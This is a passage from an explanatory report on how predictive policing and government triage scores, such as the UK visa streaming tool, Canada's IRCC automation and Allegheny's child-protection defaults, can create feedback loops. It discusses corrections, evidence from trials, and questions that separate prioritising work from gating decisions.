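If patrols should be proportional to crime, A should get 60 per cent of them, because the discovery rates are in the ratio 3 to 2. The table shows A's average share of patrols under three rules for using the records. The last column includes a correction explained below.

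| Rounds completed | All past records count (%) | Only the last round counts (%) | All records count, with correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 60 | 51 |
| 2 | 54 | 69 | 52 |
| 5 | 57 | 88 | 54 |
| 10 | 61 | 98 | 56 |
| Long run | 100 | 100 | 60 |

The column for "only the last round counts" shows Harcourt's ratchet. When all past records count, the share passes 60 per cent after eight rounds but takes well over 1,000 rounds to reach 90 per cent, compared with six rounds when only the last round counts.

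Ensign and colleagues prove that if visits find crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. But this can take a very long time when all past records count. On the average path, the second district's records grow in proportion to the first district's records raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two rates. If each district starts with 50 records, the second reaches a 90 per cent share only after more than 100 billion recorded incidents. If only the last round counted, it would take 24 rounds.

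Real systems fall between these extremes. Ensign and colleagues trained PredPol on the previous 180 days of data in their simulation. A shorter window removes old biases from the training data sooner, but it also speeds up the feedback loop.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore crime data to simulate predictive policing and found that disparities between neighbourhoods kept rising in most scenarios, especially with PredPol and with a method that used only short-term records. Racial disparities also usually grew, except when the pattern of reported crime shifted and drew patrols to different neighbourhoods.

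### Why equal districts can stay unequal

If a and b are equal, A's expected share of new records is p, the same as its share of the old ones, so the split doesn't tend towards 50–50. Each discovery still moves the share a little, but by less as records accumulate, so the share settles at a level that depends on chance in the early discoveries.

Ensign and colleagues give the distribution of the final share as Beta(n₁, n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With 75 red balls and 25 black ones, A's final share will usually be between 66 and 83 per cent, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime. For the same reason, a housing inspectorate that has made three quarters of its past visits in the east could keep making three quarters of its visits there indefinitely. An officer sent to a random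 district each day would eventually learn that the crime rates were equal.

Concentrating patrols can also look successful. In the example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, an even split discovers 25 crimes per 100 visits, and sending everyone to A discovers 30. The *hit rate*, the share of checks that find what the agency was looking for, therefore improves as the feedback loop sends more patrols to A. If discoveries were the only aim and the rates never changed, sending everyone to A would be the best policy.

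Ensign and colleagues instead assume that each district should get patrols in proportion to its crime. That is a choice about what policing is for, and it can't be derived from the mathematics. But even a force that cares only about discovering crime should worry about having no officers in B, because it wouldn't notice if crime there doubled.

### Correcting the record

The correction discounts discoveries from heavily visited places. In the urn, whenever the officer discovers a crime, someone draws another ball, and the new record goes in only if that ball has the other colour. A discovery in A therefore counts with probability 1 − p, and a discovery in B with probability p. The average additions become

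- p·a·(1 − p) for district A, and
- (1 − p)·b·p for district B.

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so it cancels, and the additions stand in the ratio a to b whatever the current split.

Suppose A already gets 90 of every 100 visits. Officers discover 27 crimes there and 2 in B, so A appears to have more than 13 times as much crime. The correction keeps one in ten of A's discoveries and nine in ten of B's, which leaves an average of 2.7 for A and 1.8 for B, a ratio of 3 to 2.

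An agency can get the same ratio without throwing away most of the data by dividing each district's discoveries by its chance of a visit. Here that gives 27/0.9 = 30 and 2/0.1 = 20. Ensign and colleagues note that survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson proposed it for samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the Oakland data. According to the estimates of drug use, the busiest area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols when paired with the second busiest, and 61.0 per cent when paired with the randomly chosen area. Without the correction, the urn sent every patrol to the busiest area both times, but with it, the urn settled close to the right shares. They then filtered the data going into PredPol in the same way, without changing the program itself, and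 ran 300 simulated years. The uncorrected splits varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones were still noisy but stayed around the right shares.

The correction has two requirements that many agencies would not meet. The agency must know the probability of each visit, and every place must have some chance of being visited, which rules out strict gating. Random checks are one way to meet the second requirement.

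The correction also recovers the rate at which officers *discover* crime, which may differ from the rate at which crime happens. If officers search more people per visit in A, a will exceed b even if the two areas have equal crime, and the correction will preserve this error. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries follow true crime rates, and they acknowledge that their solution might not work otherwise.

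### What reports from the public change

Victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Let w be the weight of public reports in the data, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which they arrive from A and B. The average additions are now

- (1 − w)·p·a + w·r₁ for district A, and
- (1 − w)·(1 − p)·b + w·r₂ for district B.

The report terms do not contain p, so they keep adding records for B even when no officer goes there. The split settles where A's share of the additions equals p. Suppose reports arrive at the true rates, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, A's share settles at 65 per cent. If reports have one tenth of the weight, it settles at 84 per cent. If the model uses reports alone, the loop disappears and A gets the correct 60 per cent.

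A modest number of accurate reports stops the feedback loop from running away but leaves some distortion. An agency whose records include both reports and incidents discovered by patrols should discount only the discovered incidents, since patrols did not produce the reports.

However, reports omit crimes that residents don't call in. If the two districts have equal crime but residents report 30 per cent of it in A and 20 per cent in B, a model trained only on reports will give A 60 per cent of patrols indefinitely, though the error will not grow.

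### The vendors' reply, and unequal reporting

This distinction helps with a dispute between the vendors and their critics. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) summarises the vendors' side. PredPol has said it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Azavea, which made the rival product HunchLab, said its data came from victims' reports of property and violent crime.

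*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses make about 80 per cent of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6 per cent. A model trained on burglaries, which victims usually report, is therefore less likely to reinforce its own predictions than one trained on drug possession, which police usually discover themselves.

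HRDAG answers that the same problem remains, because any police data will reflect unequal recording. This is only partly right, because although unequal reporting can make a model wrong, the error won't grow unless patrols also change what gets recorded. The vendors' reply doesn't resolve the problem for offences that officers have to uncover themselves. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study discussing a knife-crime model in the West Midlands, notes that arrests are a particularly poor measure of offences that police discover by stop and search.

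The fixed error can still be large. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the city's 19 urban districts. They generated six years of crimes, removed the unreported ones according to each district's reporting rate, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model chose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

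In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents were victims of crime in half a year, the highest rate of any district, and 13 per cent of victims reported it, the lowest rate. Usaquén received about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 13 per cent of residents were victims and 28 per cent of victims reported, received 26 per cent more than it should have. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so none of these errors came from a feedback loop.

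Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares because the survey could not show where within a district the unreported crimes had occurred. Few police forces have even district-level surveys. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a cheaper check that flags areas whose pattern of reports is unusual compared with similar areas, though it does not estimate how much crime goes unreported.

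The direction of the error is also hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44 per cent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims were reported, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial combinations.

### Deterrence and limits on patrols

The vendors also reply that patrols are supposed to prevent crime, so a successful patrol reduces the number of new records. The urn model leaves out this effect because a and b stay fixed however often officers visit.

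Suppose instead that the discovery rate falls steadily in both districts as their share of patrols grows, from 0.4 with almost no patrols to 0.2 with all of them in A, and from 0.3 to 0.1 in B. With patrols evenly divided, the rates are 0.3 and 0.2, as before. A's share of patrols still rises at first, but stops at 75 per cent, where officers discover a crime on 25 per cent of visits to either district. A fall in the discovery rate can therefore halt the loop well short of 100 per cent. The fall could be due to deterrence, but it could also be due to officers getting in each other's way, which would not prevent any crime.

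Capping each district's share of patrols also limits the damage. If no district may receive more than 80 per cent of visits, officers discover 24 crimes in 80 visits to A and 4 in 20 visits to B. A's share of the records approaches 86 per cent, but its share of patrols stays at 80 per cent, and the force keeps learning about B.

Real deployments often have such limits, even if no one designed them to control feedback. One American police force that used PredPol marked 24 squares in every district on every shift, so the software could move officers within a district but not between districts.

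### The Los Angeles trial

The arguments above rest on simulations and on proofs about idealised districts. The best-known experiment in a police force took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed its arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Each day, officers received a map with 20 marked squares, 500 feet on a side, and patrolled them when they had time. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst made the map, and the officers did not know which.

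Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, have a financial interest in the answer. They co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company, according to a disclosure in the published version.

The table lists results for analyst days first, then algorithm days. For North Hollywood, the algorithm counts are adjusted to match the number of analyst days.

| Division | Arrests in the whole division | Arrests in marked squares | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in marked squares |
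|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 / 1,092 | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 / 1,531 | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 2,840 / 2,702 | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Total arrests hardly changed, but arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing squares with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower. That is plausible, but the crime count covers every type the department records, including any crimes officers recorded because they were there. If extra patrols raise both arrests and recorded crimes, dividing one by the other would hide the patrols' effect on arrests.

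The trial found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Across the three divisions combined, Black people made up 49 per cent of the Black, Latino and white people arrested in the marked squares on analyst days, and 56 per cent on algorithm days. With so few arrests, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The trial also compared two ways of targeting patrols, so it cannot show what either did compared with no targeting. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether arrests were biased under both maps.

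The trial could not have detected a runaway loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random within the same divisions, so if Monday's patrols changed the crime records, they changed the records available for Tuesday's map, whichever kind it was. The algorithm also used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, so the extra arrests did not feed back into it. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if a system used arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

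### Evidence on the direction of the loop

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the loop itself. It covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, the one with 24 squares per district. In November 2019, the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the map. PredPol kept generating the old map in the background, but officers no longer received it. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers were told to patrol with similar squares they would have been told to patrol under the old settings.

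Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 marked squares, from an average of about 9, and did not appear to move to neighbouring squares. So for these crimes, the loop tends to cancel itself. Traffic incidents rose, although the evidence was weaker. PredPol did not use them as inputs, but a model trained on them would have learned from an increase that the patrols had caused.

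One input, reports of gunshots, did rise by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, which is roughly the average number of such reports. Jabri suggests that officers heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Calls from the public may therefore be less independent of patrols than the vendors' reply and the urn model assume.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the model predicts. This conclusion is better supported than the claims that predictive policing always creates a runaway loop or that victims' reports prevent one. However, the study had no data on where officers went, and it estimated changes in crime in the squares, not changes in later maps. Where crime fell, arrests for serious violence fell for white people, but there was no matching fall for Black people.

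A trial in Pittsburgh shows how weak the detection route can be. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a program that predicted serious violence partly because reports of it depend less on police presence. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones, and officers made only four arrests in about 20,000 patrols. This discovery rate of 0.0002 per patrol is far too low for arrests to drive a loop in a city that recorded over 200,000 incidents in five years. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime, so a force can't assume that its patrols will deter crime.

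Evidence about where software sent officers is easier to find but less useful for this question. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. Feedback could produce this pattern, but so could differences in crime reporting or in crime rates that existed before the software was used. Poor accuracy is a separate problem. R Street Institute's *What works in American policing part 6* describes a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which almost never matched a reported crime.

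### Loops without software

*Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment on how senior officers of Colombia's national police reason about crime reports. The officers saw how many crimes residents had reported in each of two fictional neighbourhoods, and what percentage of crimes residents report there. They earned money for picking the neighbourhood with more actual crime.

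Suppose neighbourhood A has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75 per cent, while B has 100 reports and a rate of 50 per cent. A had 160 crimes and B had 200, so the right answer is B. Officers chose correctly 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent of the time when they had to adjust for reporting, as here.

In another part of the experiment, choosing a place increased the share of its crimes that officers would see in the next round. When one place also began with higher reporting, 37 per cent of police captains became locked into overestimating crime in the same place, according to an earlier draft of the study (2025), which gives the sample as 182 captains. This loop involved no predictive model, so although the result comes from a laboratory experiment with abstract neighbourhoods, it suggests that abandoning software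 would not by itself remove the problem.

It also suggests that officers could still patrol according to the raw counts even if their force used the urn correction to correct its data perfectly. Some officers received advice from an algorithm that had already adjusted for reporting rates, and those who ignored reporting rates in their own reasoning tended to override the advice whenever it contradicted them.

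### Running the calculation for a particular agency

An agency can adapt this arithmetic to its own records before it deploys a model. It needs to estimate four things:

- the share of records that exist only because staff went to look;
- the discovery rate per visit in each area, from visits of similar length and thoroughness;
- how quickly the model discounts or discards old records;
- how the discovery rate changes when visits increase.

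Most agencies can calculate the share of discovered records and the model's memory from their own files. The discovery rates are harder to estimate, because past visits went to places that staff already suspected, and few agencies will have good evidence on what happens when visits increase. Running the simulation under several assumptions, including one with no deterrence, is therefore better than relying on a single forecast.

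One version of the simulation avoids the hardest estimate, each area's true rate, by assuming that the rate is the same everywhere. The analyst starts with the agency's real records, lets the model allocate visits, generates discoveries at the shared rate, and retrains the model on the results. Because the areas have the same rate, a sound system should gradually even out its visits. If the housing inspectorate still sends three quarters of its inspectors east after twenty simulated years, adding more inspections to its records will not correct the initial imbalance.

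## Decide whether a score sets the order of work or the decision

The result of such a simulation depends on how the agency uses the score. If the score only sets the order of visits, a wrong score wastes a visit, but that visit also produces evidence of the error. If the agency uses the score to make the decision, the error can stay hidden because nobody checks or because the score has already determined the outcome.

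Few agencies say that their systems make the decision. More often they introduce a ranking to organise the work, and it comes to determine the decision because they are short of staff and time.

### A queue that never empties

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 cases a month, has the staff to examine 300, and sorts the queue by score. A hundred of the cases involve a real problem, and the model puts 60 of those in the top 300. Staff judge every case they open on its own evidence and make no mistakes. They find 60 problems, compared with the 30 they could expect from 300 cases picked at random, which is a strong argument for prioritising by score.

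The other 700 cases, though, are in the same position as the housing inspectorate's 9,000 unvisited buildings, and 40 of them involve a real problem that the agency will not find. If the 300th case scored 58, the threshold is 58. If illness cuts capacity to 200 cases, the threshold might rise to 67 without anyone deciding to raise it.

Carrying cases over to the next month does not help. If the next 1,000 cases have similar scores, 300 of them will again score 58 or more and go ahead of everything left over. After a year, 8,400 cases are waiting, and staff have opened none that scored below 58. Choosing at random would leave just as many cases unopened, but they would not always be the low-scoring ones.

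If the agency could examine 300 cases a week, the same ranking would only set the order of work, because staff would finish the month's cases in under four weeks. When staff cannot get through every case, the effect on people at the bottom depends on the kind of work. A taxpayer who isn't audited may be pleased, but a tenant in an uninspected building is less safe. A visa applicant who needs to travel to a wedding next month will miss it whether an officer refuses the application or never opens it.

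### Gates that look like administration

A score can also decide cases that staff do open. The most obvious way is a default, where the answer on the form is already filled in and stands unless an officer changes it. Time limits are less visible, but an officer with six minutes for a "low-risk" file is unlikely to find anything that contradicts the label. Agencies also tend to give "easy" files to less experienced staff, who may be less able to recognise a hard one.

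Asking flagged applicants for extra proof is the easiest of these to defend, but it can do the most damage to the records. Suppose 100 flagged and 100 unflagged applicants all meet the rules. The agency asks only the flagged group for four additional documents, and each applicant has a 95 per cent chance of producing each one in acceptable form. The chance of producing all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so officers refuse about 19 flagged applicants for insufficient evidence and no unflagged ones. Every officer has decided on the evidence in the file, but the flagged group now has a higher refusal rate in the records even though both groups were equally eligible.

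### The UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. David Bolt, then the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool twice. According to his report *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a clerk entered the application, the tool worked through a series of yes/no questions, and an officer then decided the case. Green meant low risk. Red applications were high-risk and appeared to have a "greater likelihood of refusal", so the rating partly predicted what the department's own officers would do.

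*An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes a later version as a database that gave points for the applicant's nationality and for the "immigration harm" that enforcement staff had recorded among similar applicants over the previous 12 months. Occupation, sponsor, age and travel history could also count. The database was closer to a points table than to machine learning, but either can produce the same feedback.

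The rating affected how much work an application received. The table gives figures for visit visa applications from January and February 2017 at the Croydon office. The last column is the daily target for a trained officer.

| Rating | Applications | Refused (%) | Decisions expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6 | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9 | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4 | 25 |

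In a 7.5-hour working day, these targets allow six minutes for a green application and eighteen for a red one. Amber and red applications also received extra scrutiny, which could include verifying documents, telephoning employers and interviewing sponsors. Istanbul had a fourth rating, "super green", for applications that junior staff could decide at 100 a day.

Disagreeing with the colour rating took more effort than agreeing with it. By the time of the 2020 report, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no checks had taken place and no adverse information had arrived. The accompanying guidance said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued". Bolt had already warned in 2017 that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", partly because managers mainly checked decisions that departed from the rating. Croydon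 had more than 3,600 such decisions in two months and only five managers to review them.

The Home Office strongly rejected this criticism. It said the rating was indicative and helped to allocate work, and that officers still assessed each applicant's credibility and evidence. The grant rates partly support this. Officers granted nearly half of the red visit applications in the table. For settlement visas, which allow people to live in the UK, Croydon granted 72 per cent of red applications and 62.5 per cent of amber ones. In 2019, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after finding the evidence sufficient.

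Green ratings seem more likely than red ones to have set the decision. For visitor visas from Africa, officials told Bolt in August 2019 that officers granted 99.5 per cent of green applications and 55 per cent of red ones. Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they considered every green one on its merits. If they did not, some applicants who failed to meet the rules would have received visas, and the records would not show them as refusals.

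### What the claimants alleged and what the inspectors found

In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by race, in breach of the Equality Act 2010, and that it contained a feedback loop. According to JCWI's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, officers were more likely to refuse applicants from those countries, and the refusals then helped determine which nationalities stayed on the list.

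The calculation about extra documents shows how this could happen even if no officer is prejudiced. Suppose the list includes every nationality with a refusal rate above 15 per cent, and officers ask only listed nationalities for the four documents. A listed nationality whose applicants all meet the rules has a refusal rate of 19 per cent, so it stays on the list. An unlisted nationality with equally good applicants has a rate of zero, so it stays off. If the two had started in the opposite positions, they would have stayed in those instead.

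The case ended before a judge ruled on either argument. The Home Office agreed to suspend the tool from 7 August 2020 while it redesigned the process, and said it would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality". JCWI said this effectively conceded the claim, and called the case the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using 'Visa Streaming' Algorithm* (2020), by the American privacy group EPIC, more accurately describes the outcome as a settlement.

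The inspectors' reports support parts of the alleged loop, showing that nationality counted towards the rating and that the rating affected time, checks and the need for a manager's approval. Internal guidance from October 2017 also listed "previous refusals" among the standard "building blocks" of streaming, but Bolt does not report how much weight refusals had, or whether any nationality stayed on a list because of them.

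It is also unclear how many refusals the rating itself caused. Officers refused red visit applications 14 times as often as green ones, but the tool was meant to identify applications likely to fail. A fair test would compare similar applications with different colours. Croydon staff nearly created the conditions for one when they temporarily deleted a question, which turned some applications amber that would normally have been green. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications from an ordinary day could have helped show the rating's effect, but Bolt mentions only the extra work.

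Weaker evidence suggests that the colours influenced decisions. When inspectors disputed particular decisions in 2017, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. In *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), a Home Office manager recalled that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". The grant rates show that red did not always mean refusal, but the remark suggests how some staff understood the colours.

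The Home Office also judged the tool by its officers' decisions. An internal review in 2018 found that officers had granted 65 per cent of red applications from India and 88 per cent of amber ones, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". If the colours had influenced those decisions, the review was judging the tool partly by its own effects.

### What replaced the streaming tool

The first replacement left out nationality. Staff checked each application for four things: recent travel to or residence in certain countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income, two years of employment, and a stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three criteria went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. In October 2021, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, this time with a minister's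 formal authorisation.

According to Neal, a nationality can qualify for the new list through the number of its nationals who have claimed asylum in the UK, or through its refusal rate under two immigration rules on deception. The refusal criterion is narrower than the one JCWI described, but it allows a similar feedback loop. Officials check applicants of listed nationalities more closely, so they are likely to find more deception, which helps to keep those nationalities on the list. In one week, Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that the new system had sent for checking, a notable increase on earlier numbers. Finding more forgeries is a real benefit of targeting, but it can also raise a nationality's refusal rate. The asylum criterion works differently, because people refused by officers rarely get the chance to claim asylum in the UK.

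Neal's inspectors also found a requirement that was not in the published policy. For one nationality, officers could refuse an application without the extra checks its risk profile called for, but they had to send it for checking before granting it. Checks required only before an approval can overturn a planned approval but not a refusal.

The new system appears to influence decisions less than the old one. Inspectors sampled 100 applications and found no sign in 81 that the routing had affected the result. In the other 19, the officer wrote that they had taken the routing into account, which staff described as standard wording. But case notes are unlikely to show an influence the officer did not notice.

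This clearly affected waiting times. The Home Office decided 92 per cent of the non-complex applications received on 1 November 2022 within 15 working days, compared with 50 per cent of the complex ones, although everyone paid the same standard fee. Junior officers also had a target of 40 to 50 decisions a day, and applications they passed to a senior colleague did not count towards it. In January 2023, the Home Office still called the system "interim".

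### Marriages and enforcement cases

The Home Office has used a similar traffic-light system for couples who give notice of marriage when one or both may lack secure immigration status. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* describes a version introduced in April 2019, which the department developed by applying machine learning to about three years of earlier marriage referrals. A red light sends the couple for investigation, so the tool determines which couples are investigated, even if officials decide what follows. Between 20 and 25 per cent of marriages involving Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian nationals received a red light. The Home Office said that nationality alone did not determine the result and that the system was not indirectly biased. This account dates from April 2021, when the tool's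 eight criteria were still secret.

IPIC, short for "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases", recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action, and its training materials mention deportations and bail conditions. In late 2024 it was in use across the immigration system, and the Home Office was still refusing to list the decisions on which the tool makes recommendations. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the group obtained after a year of requests, reports that officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Because recommendations are easier to accept than to reject, they work partly as default decisions, even though the tool's name suggests that it sets the order of work.

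### Automatic approval in Canada

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) lets its tools approve applications but not refuse them. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that some of the tools' rules come from machine learning on earlier files, which estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar application. The target outcome is therefore the department's own past approvals. Staff review the rules before use, and the system cannot write new ones on its own.

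For visitor visas, the tool sorts applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones (whether the person meets the conditions for a visit). An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. The tool never recommends a refusal, and all other applications go to an officer for a full review. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) dates the first models, for China and India, to 2018, and a third model for all other countries to January 2022.

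This design has a clear advantage over the British one, because a mistaken automatic approval does the applicant no harm and no officer sees a recommendation to refuse. But it does not remove the feedback loop. Suppose officers reading 1,000 applications would refuse 200 of them. If the tool approves 500, including 10 that officers would have refused, the officers see only the other 500 and refuse 190. Their refusal rate rises from 20 to 38 per cent without any change in the applicants or the standards. An officer who spends years on such files may come to expect a refusal. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. This is sensible, but training alone is a weak safeguard.

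If IRCC retrained the tool on all its recent files, the 500 automatic approvals would also become labels, and the tool would be learning from its own output. This type of application would appear to have a perfect record, because the 10 doubtful cases would be among the approvals. Past approvals can also help an applicant directly, since IRCC lists applications from certain people approved to visit in the previous ten years as an example of non-complex files. An applicant from a group that officers used to refuse too often is less likely to have a past approval. They may still get a visa, but more slowly and after closer scrutiny.

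IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes the most useful safeguard. The department sends a percentage of the applications that the tool has selected for approval to officers for full review instead. If it chooses these applications at random and the officers do not know why they received them, the officers' decisions can reveal the 10 doubtful approvals in the example. These reviews would also supply labels that the tool did not produce. But they compare the tool with officers, so they cannot show whether officers were approving the right people. The briefing also lists legal, privacy and bias reviews, and reports that the system can assess non-complex files for eligibility 87 per cent faster.

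IRCC also has a tool that looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud. The department uses those patterns to pick out new applications for further verification. Officers who decide individual applications do not receive the tool's output directly, but the detection route still applies, because some applicants face additional checks as a result of what officers found in earlier ones.

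Canada requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for many such systems, a questionnaire whose weighted answers give an impact level from I to IV. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. But IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says tools are exempt if they neither make nor recommend a decision. IRCC therefore lists the assessment as not required for its study-permit triage, which assigns applications to officers using rules that officers wrote. The exemption assumes that sorting is separate from deciding, and an assessment should test that assumption.

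Applicants can see little of this sorting. The University of Toronto study *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the visitor-visa tool's impact assessment and official peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency and safeguards, while applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. Applicants also described waiting as a serious consequence in itself, but the department's assessment rated the effects of delay as at most moderate and reversible, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

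People who post on Reddit about their visas are probably more likely than other applicants to have had trouble, and their posts cannot show whether the tool changed any decision. The study is better evidence that applicants cannot tell whether it did. One immigration lawyer told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system has classified them. Another argued that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once someone has flagged it as high-risk. That is plausible, but it is one lawyer's impression. IRCC replied that its tools do not make or alter decisions, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

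### Allegheny's defaults

Allegheny County's child-protection tool falls between a ranking and a fixed rule. The county's Department of Human Services describes two "protocols" for reports that the county is not required to investigate. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the software selects "screen in" by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, it selects "screen out" by default. In both cases, the call screener sees the protocol's name instead of the score, and a supervisor can override the default.

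This counts as gating because the score decides the case unless someone intervenes, but interventions are common. In an early study, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" decisions to screen in. They did not simply accept the default, then, but the override rate does not show how much the default affected decisions. Before the county had the tool, screeners screened out one in four of the highest-risk reports. If the two figures cover similar cases, the early default made little difference for the highest-risk reports.

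Overrides of the low-risk default matter more for the feedback loop than overrides of the high-risk default. When the low-risk default screens out a family, the placement model gets no label for that family. If a supervisor overrides the default, the county investigates and can learn that the model was wrong. Overriding the high-risk default instead removes a label that the county would otherwise have had. An auditor should therefore ask for the two override rates separately.

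There is still a good case for the low-risk default. Before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports, and each investigation intruded on a family. A written default is also easier to challenge than the hidden threshold in an overloaded queue, because the county has published the cut-offs and anyone can argue that 12 is too high.

### Questions that tell prioritising from gating

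An agency's description of its system is a poor guide to whether the score sets the order of work or the decision. The following questions are more useful, and a reviewer can answer most of them from records or by watching staff for a day.

- What happens to a case that nobody opens? The agency should know what share of cases in each score band staff reach before the deadline, and what share they never reach.
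- What happens if the officer does nothing? If the case then follows the score, the score is a default.
- How much more work is it to disagree with the score than to agree? This includes minutes, signatures, written explanations and any effect on the officer's targets.
- Do people with high and low scores have to prove the same things, and do extra checks come before refusals as well as approvals?
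- How often do staff depart from the score in each direction? Croydon's officers departed from 18 per cent of red and green ratings combined, which conceals rates of 49 per cent for red and under 4 per cent for green.
- When the system settles a case automatically, does the result enter the training data as if a person had decided it?
- Would the same file have had a different result with a different score? Override rates cannot answer this, because an officer who agrees with a score may have reached the same view independently. The agency needs an experiment, or an accident that changes the scores and leaves the files alone.

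## Measure how far a visible score changes staff decisions

Suppose staff can see the scores and investigate 80 of the 100 families that score 20. If they would have investigated 75 of those families anyway, the scores changed only five decisions, and any feedback through staff decisions depends on those five.

Nobody can watch the same team decide the same case both with and without the score, so researchers have to find comparable cases. They have tried three main designs in American child protection agencies:

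- An agency can hide the score in cases it picks at random. The two sets of cases are alike on average, so any difference in decisions beyond chance comes from the score.
- A technical fault can display wrong scores. Researchers can then compare families with the same displayed score but different correct scores, or the reverse.
- Researchers can compare decisions before and after an agency introduces a tool. This needs no special arrangements, but anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result.

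### A trial in which staff did not follow the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial that covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers read each report and decided whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal within two years. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. When a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of cases.

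The teams investigated about 30 per cent of families whether or not they could see the score. More surprisingly, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring families at similar rates in both cases.

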